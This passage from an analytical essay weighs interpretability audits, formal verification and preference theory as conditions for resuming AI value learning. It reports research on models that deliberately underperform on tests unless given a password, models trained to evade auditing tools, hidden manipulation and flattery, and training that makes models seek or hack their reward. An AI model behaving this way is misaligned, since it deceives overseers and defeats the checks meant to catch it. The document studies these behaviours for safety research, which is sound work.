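| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |

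The three best tools do not look inside the network. Tools that do look inside raised average success on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the investigator slightly worse against models with the stronger training not to confess. One reason was that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. For example, SAE features pointed to competitive programming in a model that faked solutions to impossible coding problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence.

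Some of the planted behaviours come close to manipulation. One model secretly tries to make users emotionally attached, and another always flatters them. The investigator found these reliably through conversation alone, because the models displayed them in ordinary replies. Finding them is therefore no evidence that a tool can recognise manipulation from a model's internals. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knew this. AuditBench can measure how often a tool finds a bad aim, but it can't measure how often the tool raises a false alarm on a clean model, because it includes none.

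*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models in its audit. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, with odd but harmless habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and flagging all three clean models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

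Probes correctly indicated deception in one underperformer that reading transcripts had not exposed, but the harmless habits also triggered them. The most effective method was training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both underperformers but sometimes improved clean models too. The red team had built its models to evade detection, so they may be harder to catch than models that go wrong by accident, and one blue team is too few to estimate error rates. Still, the exercise shows why false alarms, which waste time during the wait, matter more at its end, because inspectors who flag every clean model can never approve one.

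Auditors' success also depends on how the aim was planted. In models with planted biases in clinical judgement, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors recovered racial bias most often and age bias least. They did much better on models that stated their bias more often, which a manipulative system would have good reason to avoid doing. For auditors who could not look inside the models, the correlation between how often a model stated its bias and how well they did was 0.79.

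### Whether reliable detection is a reasonable goal

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A month later Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deception and should be treated as one safeguard among several. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

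Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way. It used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, so inspectors who rely on written reasoning may miss more.

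These changes make sense for companies that have to investigate misbehaviour in their current models, but they are less encouraging for someone waiting to resume value learning. A monitor that catches many cases of deception is useful in a company with other safeguards, but an inspector who has to approve a value learner needs reason to think there is no manipulation, which full understanding would have provided.

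Recent work on neurons has made full understanding seem more achievable. Many researchers had turned to SAEs because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Apparent mixtures often turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one treats as a single thing.

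Research at Anthropic supports part of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap read these outputs with the Jacobian lens, which averages how changes at many positions in a text affect what follows. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that noisy positions can corrupt this average and offers an improved version, so the 1% figure may change.

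*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through neurons and finds that neurons describe a computation as compactly as SAE features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied that the field also hoped to explain behaviour outside the training data and foresee problems before they occur. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on familiar text may not do either.

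Even perfectly readable neurons would not solve the therapist problem, because a neuron for gullibility could have the same label in the good therapist and the bad one. The difference would be in its connections to the rest of the network. These are hard to read because two components that never act together on real text can still have a strong connection, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. This happens because the network squeezes many features through a limited space. An inspector could mistake such a connection for part of a plan. Turner and colleagues also still treat neurons as mixing several features, so the dispute over neurons is not settled.

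In practice, neurons are useful but not decisive. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, in a study that compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared. Developers could keep one, but the comparison would not expose a bad aim that the original model already had.

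### A condition for ending the wait

Any test of whether interpretability is good enough should directly measure the ability that is required. One group would train weak value learners with equally detailed models of humans. Some would serve their users' interests and others would seek approval even at the users' expense, but all would behave well in ordinary tests. A second group would use the interpretability tool to classify them, without seeing the training data or knowing how many of each there were. The first group should produce the approval-seeking learners through several kinds of training, including ordinary training on flawed ratings, and should train some models to evade the tool.

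As a rough standard, suppose inspectors of value learners must meet the rates required in the transit example, passing at least 90% of good models and at most 9% of bad ones. If they approve no manipulative models, they need to have examined at least 32 of them to be 95% confident that the true rate of wrongful approval is below 9%, because 0.91³² ≈ 0.049. If they approve one by mistake, they need to have examined at least 51. To be equally confident that they pass at least 90% of good models, they would have to examine 29 good models and approve them all. These numbers assume that the test models resemble the ones inspected later.

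Current detection rates are far below this. In the transit example, a check that caught 15% of the bad designs and never rejected a good one would only raise the probability that an approved design is good from 0.17 to 0.19. At 58%, AuditBench's best overall rate, the probability would be 0.32, still well short of the 0.67 target. Assuming no false alarms is also generous, given the blue team's experience. The number of models is a smaller obstacle, since AuditBench's 56 are close to the 61 that a flawless result would require. But the collection would need to include clean models, and pairs of models that know the same things about people but differ in whether they serve them.

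## Judging whether formal methods are good enough

Tests of interpretability tools cover only a sample of models, whereas a proof can cover every case. For example, someone who proves that a program never divides by zero does not have to try every input. Formal methods could therefore support an exit condition better than any number of audits, but only if the proof addresses the right property and assumes an accurate picture of the world.

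### What a guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety guarantee with three parts. A specification states exactly which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It could prove that a train's controller sends the brake command at every red signal, but not that the train stops.

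If the specification is wrong, the proof is still valid but the system may be useless or harmful. A railway on which no train ever moves satisfies any rule against collisions. If the world model is wrong, the proof is valid only for a world that differs from the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

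(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each day, a proof that a property holds for ten years (3,650 days) guarantees only about a 0.69 probability that it does.

If the verifier has a bug, a proof it accepts may be false. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a bug in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For a tiny piece of text at an enormously distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Combining the two results yields a proof that an empty text is not empty, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The bug was outside the kernel, Lean's small proof-checking core. Listing the axioms behind the false proof would have shown an extra one that assumes the compiler is correct. Lean's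 developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and finished the rest in five days.

Errors in the proof are the easiest to guard against. A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people can inspect the checker and run a second one written by someone else. The specification and the world model have no such simple check.

### Two transit rules that engineers can prove

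The transit network from the earlier example shows what formal methods handle well. Let Sᵢ(t) be the set of track sections that train i occupies at time t. "No two trains occupy one track section" then becomes

Sᵢ(t) ∩ Sⱼ(t) = ∅ for all times t and all trains i ≠ j.

Suppose the signalling program admits a train to a section only when the section is empty and no other train has permission to enter. If the trains start in separate sections, no permitted move can put two trains in the same section, so they stay apart however long the system runs.

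This proof assumes that a train without permission can stop in time. A train moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, that is 200 metres. A program that starts braking 250 metres before the boundary is safe as long as the brakes achieve at least 0.8 metres per second squared. Wet leaves, which the world model omits, could reduce the rate to 0.5. The train would then need 400 metres and run 150 metres into a section that may contain another train, even though the proof contains no error.

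"No wait exceeds 12 minutes" is also easy to write formally: for every station and every moment t during operating hours, a train opens its doors there between t and t + 12. If six evenly spaced trains run on a loop that takes an hour, one reaches each station every ten minutes. If none runs early and none is more than two minutes late, no gap exceeds 12 minutes. One breakdown would leave a gap of about 20 minutes, so engineers must either assume that trains do not break down or settle for a limit on the probability of a long wait.

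Even this example involves people. A passenger who cannot board a full train waits for the next one, and passengers who hold the doors make trains late. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to include people without predicting what they will do. The world model lists everything a person might do, and the proof has to hold for all of it. For instance, engineers could write a model in which passengers may hold the doors in any pattern up to a fixed time limit. Such a model includes about as little about people as a useful model can, so it suits a system built while value learning is postponed.

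### Trying to write "good for the city's residents"

A city does not want separated trains for their own sake. It wants a network that is good for its residents, and a planner might start with a measurable substitute, such as a shorter average journey. Suppose 90,000 people live in the centre and 10,000 on the outskirts. Closing the outer line and moving its trains inwards saves each central resident 3 minutes a day and costs each outer resident 20. The average falls by

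(90,000 × 3 − 10,000 × 20) / 100,000 = 0.7 minutes,

so the plan meets the specification while stranding a tenth of the city. The planner could add a minimum number of daily trains for every district, but a system that optimises hard could run them at three in the morning. Further repairs would have to cover fares, noise, rents and people who have not moved to the city yet. Each requires a decision about how one resident's loss compares with another's gain, and no proof can supply that decision. This is Goodhart's law again, and Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a powerful optimiser is going to work against it.

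The planner could instead define a good network as one that residents would approve after careful study. The world model would then have to predict their judgement, which requires a detailed model of the residents. It would also have to settle cases in which they still disagree.

Another approach is to learn the specification from people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues list serious difficulties with this. More data cannot close the gap between behaviour and preferences, the results depend heavily on assumptions about how choices reflect preferences, and people usually cannot read the learned reward function. A verifier might still prove that a design scores above 0.9 on such a function. But in the 2019 fine-tuning experiments, the summaries that scored well mostly copied their source text, so a proof of their scores would not have shown that they were good summaries.

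AI systems can make some of this work easier by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates give different results, but someone still has to choose between the candidates.

### How cheap proof has become

Until recently, proving a property could take years, even when engineers could write it down. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) reports that 15 people needed six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, which meant rewriting its proof so that a computer could check every step. The theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry.

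| What they formalised | Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, before current AI | 15 people | 6 years |
| Feit–Thompson and three further theorems | An AI workflow from a team based mainly at Tsinghua University | About 7 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of Claude agents with occasional human direction | 11 days |
| The whole classification | Dozens of AI agents under the direction of Axiom's staff | 24 days |

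Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how AI agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to formalize a proof of the theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded on a platform that kept a shared map of the theorems and how they depended on each other. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and otherwise commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents usually checked that an intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reviewed the result and confirmed that it assumes only the axioms of mathematics. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that Buzzard has a five-year grant to do the same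 job. The agents ran on a general-purpose model, so their success does not show that a system without human models could have done this.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a larger project with more human direction. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills about 15,000 pages. The formal version has 43.1 million lines. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. In one case, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and took another route, as they report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Axiom released its complete formal check of the classification less than eight weeks after a member of the Tsinghua team said, in early September, that one was still a huge distance away.

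When proofs are easy to produce, the weak point is the statement of the theorem. Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any competent reader of Lean would notice that. The statement of the classification is much harder to check, because it rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote the post in November, nobody Buzzard had met claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a classification, since a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The same reasoning doesn't apply to specifications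 of what people want, because a wrong specification of a good transit network may be easier to satisfy than the right one, as the railway without moving trains shows.

### Verified software and unverified networks

The same methods are now being applied to widely used software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. The security firm Zellic has published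 a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete compiled program running on Linux. Because the proof is about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, as *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains.

These proofs still depend on a model of the machine. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

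Neural networks are much harder to verify than ordinary programs. A typical property to check is local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given input gets the same label. In many networks, each neuron either passes a signal on or outputs zero. Over a range of inputs it may do either, so a verifier has to allow for both. Fifty such neurons give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Verifiers can rule out many combinations together, but the work still grows quickly. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit at about one million neurons, and only in special cases. That figure is rough, and it applies to a modest property, since local robustness does not show that the original label was right, let alone that a language model is honest with its users.

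There are ways to avoid analysing the whole network. Engineers can verify its output, such as a finished timetable, and ignore how the network produced it. Where a network controls something continuously, they can look for a certificate, a mathematical object that implies the property and is much easier to check than to find. For the loop line, let gᵢ be the gap in minutes ahead of train i, and let

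V = Σ(gᵢ − 10)².

Suppose a neural network controls trains that should run 10 minutes apart, and let V be the sum of the squared differences between each gap and 10. Gaps of 7 and 13 minutes, with the rest at 10, give V = 18. Holding one train for a minute changes those gaps to 8 and 12, and V falls to 8. If engineers can prove that every correction reduces V by at least a fixed percentage, V is a certificate that the trains will return to even spacing, whatever happens inside the neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann considers certificates promising for systems such as power grids, where a direct proof about the neural network may be too difficult. An AI system would search for the certificate, and a small trusted program would check it.

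Both shortcuts are less useful for a value learner. Its outputs include conversations, and what matters is their effect on the person. No one has a quantity like V for determining whether a conversation respects that person's interests.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out an ambitious version of the programme in 2023. They would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors that come with physics-based proofs and reveal any tampering, then combine these into larger systems with their own proofs. Ordinary verified code would replace neural networks in important places, and AI would write that code or extract it from what a network had learned. Early products might include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted area.

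Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly get accurate enough data about starting conditions to support strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and welcomes verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Engineers can prove that the DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list, but the objection applies if they try to prove that it makes nothing dangerous, because they would need to know what every possible sequence does in a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human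 cells.

They have three answers to the broader complaint that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but doesn't eliminate it. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if that is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model is possible too.

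The last answer is the weakest. A guarantee has to cover every part of the world that might matter, not just the part a dangerous system must be right about to exploit it. It also needs a model that people can audit, even though the system's own knowledge may be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

Safeguarded AI, the programme behind Ammann's plan, belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple used to lead it. It began in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a specification. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. Because AI was improving faster than expected, the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for writing, storing and checking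 formal work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has also shifted its applications towards cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write than in most fields.

Events have supported the optimists' view that proofs would become easier to produce. Ammann's plan gives the critics some support on the rest of the dispute. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as this happens, and considers it an unsolved problem how to elicit and combine the preferences of the people a specification affects. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may yet produce better tools for both.

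### What to require before resuming

Someone setting the terms of a wait in late 2026 no longer has to make easier proof search a condition, because AI agents can often prove a property of ordinary software in days or weeks if people can state it exactly. The terms should instead require such proofs immediately. To catch a bug like the reversed reward in the 2019 experiments, a specification could require the training program to add the reward model's score and subtract the penalty for drifting from natural language. Proving that the program does this would not show what aims the network acquires when training runs as intended.

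Proofs about a value learner should pass at least two independent checkers and use only standard axioms, as the Fermat proof does. People outside the project should also read every definition in the statement, which nobody is known to have done for the classification.

The specification itself needs to be tested before anyone tries to prove that a system meets it. An outside team, with AI systems at least as capable as the planned value learner, would search for behaviour that satisfies the specification but that the affected people reject once they have had time to study it. The specification passes if a long search finds none. A specification that required only a shorter average journey would fail quickly. The test relies on people's considered judgement, so it can give the wrong result if they judge badly.

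For the world model, the condition should require a written list of every assumption about people and a test of the model's predictions on people its builders have not studied. The method that worked for passengers holding doors will not be enough. If the model allows that a user might react to any message by doing something harmful, no message can be proved safe and the system can only stay silent. If the model rules out some reactions, somebody has to justify excluding them with evidence about how people respond to persuasion.

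Observation alone cannot establish that a world model is reliable enough. By the formula above, a 99% guarantee over ten years requires a daily chance of error below about 1 in 360,000. Observers would need roughly 3,000 years without an error to be 95% confident of that, or three years with 1,000 comparable and independent systems. It is more practical to require a monitor that detects when an assumption has failed and switches to a safe fallback. A train can measure its own braking and slow down when the rate drops below 0.8. A value learner would need an equally clear sign that it has misjudged a person, and a response that is safe even though its model of them is wrong.

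## Judging whether theory is good enough

Proving that a system serves people's preferences requires a theory of what those preferences are. Someone who drinks tea every morning may enjoy tea, want less caffeine, and suspect that coffee would be better after a week of getting used to it. The theory has to specify which of these counts as a preference. It has to explain how to infer preferences from behaviour that includes habits and mistakes, and how to extend them to situations the person has never faced, such as a drug that changes which drinks taste good. Developers also need to know how to make a trained system keep to the preferences it has inferred, because its training may have taught it to pursue a good score instead.

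Mathematicians have studied the inference question most closely, and their best-known result is negative.

### Why behaviour does not determine preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. It represents wants as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A "planner" p turns the reward function into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

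Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their proof uses three artificial explanations that fit any behaviour whatsoever. Applied to a single choice of tea over coffee, they look like this:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the person chooses |
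|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational coffee-lover | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| Indifferent person with a habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

All three people would choose tea every morning for years. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

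The ambiguity is a problem for an assistant that has to order the drink. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the assistant orders tea with probability q. Its expected loss is 1 − q if the person loves tea and q if the person loves coffee. Whatever q is, one of these is at least ½. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

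Preferring the simplest explanation favours the three artificial ones, even though perfect anti-rationality seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour when its planner is applied to its reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The artificial ones are barely longer than that description. For instance, the tea-lover's reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

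A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is. One experiment found that irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under a standard simplicity rule, which halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of length, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. Even if the realistic explanation were short, reversing both its reward function and its planner would give the same behaviour and add only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

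Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which a few basic operations are short. They also argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are long. The result about the reversed explanation is the more worrying of the two, and it needs only the assumption about the language.

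### What extra assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that observation alone cannot supply. Strong ones recover a lot. If people always chose optimally, watching them in enough different environments would determine their reward function, apart from its scale and starting point. People do not choose optimally, so researchers often assume "noisy rationality" instead, where better options are only more likely. For two drinks, this gives

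ln(P(tea) / P(coffee)) = β(R(tea) − R(coffee)),

where β measures how reliably the person follows the rewards. Someone who picks tea on eight days out of ten has odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If β is 1, tea is ahead by 1.39. If the observer knows only that β is positive, tea is still ahead, by an unknown amount. If β may be negative, even the order is lost.

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, whereas many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose the tea stands at the front of the shelf, and people tend to take whatever is in front. Adding a term h for this tendency gives

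1.39 = β(R(tea) − R(coffee)) + h.

With β = 1 and h = 2, the same eight cups of tea imply a preference for coffee of 0.61. The observer cannot find h by counting more cups.

An experiment could estimate h. If two identical cups of tea are on the shelf and the person takes the front one 88% of the time, h is about 2. This works only if the person does not care which cup they get and the front position has the same pull when the drinks differ. Both are normative assumptions, though they seem easier to accept than perfect rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar 2019 attempt as a promising first try. That attempt starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

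People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. A language model trained on their writing can probably learn these assumptions, which would explain how GPT-4 reports ordinary human judgements so well. This doesn't refute the theorem, because treating what people say about each other's wants as good evidence of those wants is itself a normative assumption. Developers who rely on it also inherit its weaknesses. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values vary with the order of the questions. A human-model-free system would not have learned these assumptions, so researchers would have to write them down before using it to infer anyone's preferences.

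### What agent foundations has delivered

Agent foundations is the study of what an ideal reasoner would be. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes the part of this work that MIRI championed and later moved away from. In standard models, an agent is separate from its environment, interacts with it through fixed channels, and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It runs on hardware that others can alter, and it may have to judge a successor more capable than itself. Researchers studying "embedded agency" try to describe good reasoning under these conditions.

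Decision theory is one of its topics. Imagine two copies of a program that must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, a program considers only what its choice causes. Defecting gains it 1 point whatever the other copy does, so both defect and get 1 each. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, a program takes into account that both copies run the same procedure and will make the same choice. It cooperates because both cooperating gives it 2 points and both defecting gives it 1. This could matter for the worry about threats, since whether someone gains by threatening a system depends on how that system makes decisions.

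The field has also produced theorems. Logical induction, published by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and guarantees that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. Other work shows that two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

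None of these results is about what a particular person wants. How useful they are to someone waiting for better theory depends on what the theory is supposed to do, and Rice and Manheim find that its supporters have given different answers. A modest aim is to make researchers less confused about agency so that they make fewer mistakes. Supporters compare building aligned AI without this understanding to flying to the Moon without calculus. A more ambitious aim is a theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system from the ground up and understand how it reasons. The most demanding aim is a theory that predicts roughly how any advanced system will behave, including one that developers trained without understanding it.

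Developers who intend to train their value learner in the usual way would need the most demanding version of the theory, or at least one that applies to trained networks, because a theory for building some other kind of system would not cover it. Shah has criticised the hope for such theories because they have to hold through several levels of approximation between the mathematics and the machine. If there were four levels and each had an 80% chance of preserving the important properties, all four would do so only 41% of the time. The modest aim of ending the field's confusion avoids this problem, but it is a poor condition for ending the postponement because it is hard to tell when a field has stopped being confused.

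### Theories built from trained models

A newer line of work starts with the networks that exist. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's answers more likely and others less so. Let z be 1 for answers with some trait and 0 for the rest, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability, averaging 1 overall. The change in the share of answers with the trait is then

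Δ(share) = Cov(w, z),

where the covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader. These answers happen to be correct more often, so an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the other answers by 0.95. Their share rises to 24%, although nobody rewarded mentioning the grader. If the ratio between the two factors stayed the same, their share would pass 90% after 16 updates. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". In language models trained with a common reinforcement learning method, their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

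The equation gives the change once the factors are known. Predicting the factors before training is harder, and a developer who wants to avoid hidden aims needs those predictions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments about those pressures, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

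*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what a grader rewards may help in every environment, so practice in one strengthens it for the others, whereas a trick for one type of coding problem improves only when the AI practises that type. In the essay's simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. This mathematical model assumes that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and that skill gained in one way of thinking never helps the other. *Physics of RL* warns against taking its details seriously and proposes testing the idea on small AI models whose starting skills researchers can set.

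*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the growth in reward-seeking seen in o3. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, which would fit the theory, but that explanation comes after the fact, and a theory mature enough to support an exit condition would have predicted the difference.

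The field's basic terms are also unsettled. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. A game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that decides against faking its test results because the grader would notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that poor vocabulary is holding alignment science back, and suggests describing models by the computations that influence their actions and that training strengthens or weakens.

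This research could progress quickly because each training run is a test. It concerns how to make a system keep to a target, and it would be just as useful to someone with a bad target.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as a case of David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Similarly, no description of a person's behaviour implies what their reward function is. If so, research on reward learning can show what follows from a normative assumption, but choosing the assumption is partly philosophy.

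Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, thinks philosophy is the main obstacle. Dai (2019) writes in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions. One way to get them is to solve the important problems in advance and program the solutions into an AI system. Another is to solve and program in "metaphilosophy", which Dai defines as understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. Philosophers have no account of what would settle a disagreement about whether a person's habits or considered wishes matter more, whereas mathematicians know what would settle one about a theorem.

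Dai applies this to MIRI's old plan to build a "Friendly AI" itself. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that the plan was bad even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy, partly because a small team would have relied on its own controversial theory of what values are. Dai also thinks that philosophical progress is very slow compared with technological progress, and that this is a reason to pause or slow AI development. Steven Byrnes, replying partly as devil's advocate, says that any project to build superintelligence will have this problem, so the plan's critics have to compare it with a realistic alternative. Anyone deciding what to wait for faces the same challenge, because a condition that requires philosophers to agree on the nature of value may never be met.

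The main reply to Dai is that good engineering does not need a complete theory. Engineers built working steam engines about a century before anyone developed thermodynamics. Paul Christiano made a related point about AI in an essay that *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits after ten years. He argued that developers might reach AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so researchers should learn to align systems built by known methods. Much of the field now works this way. But he added that nobody yet knew how to align such a system and that building one might not teach them how. His essay therefore supports starting work without a new theory, but it does not show that the work will succeed.

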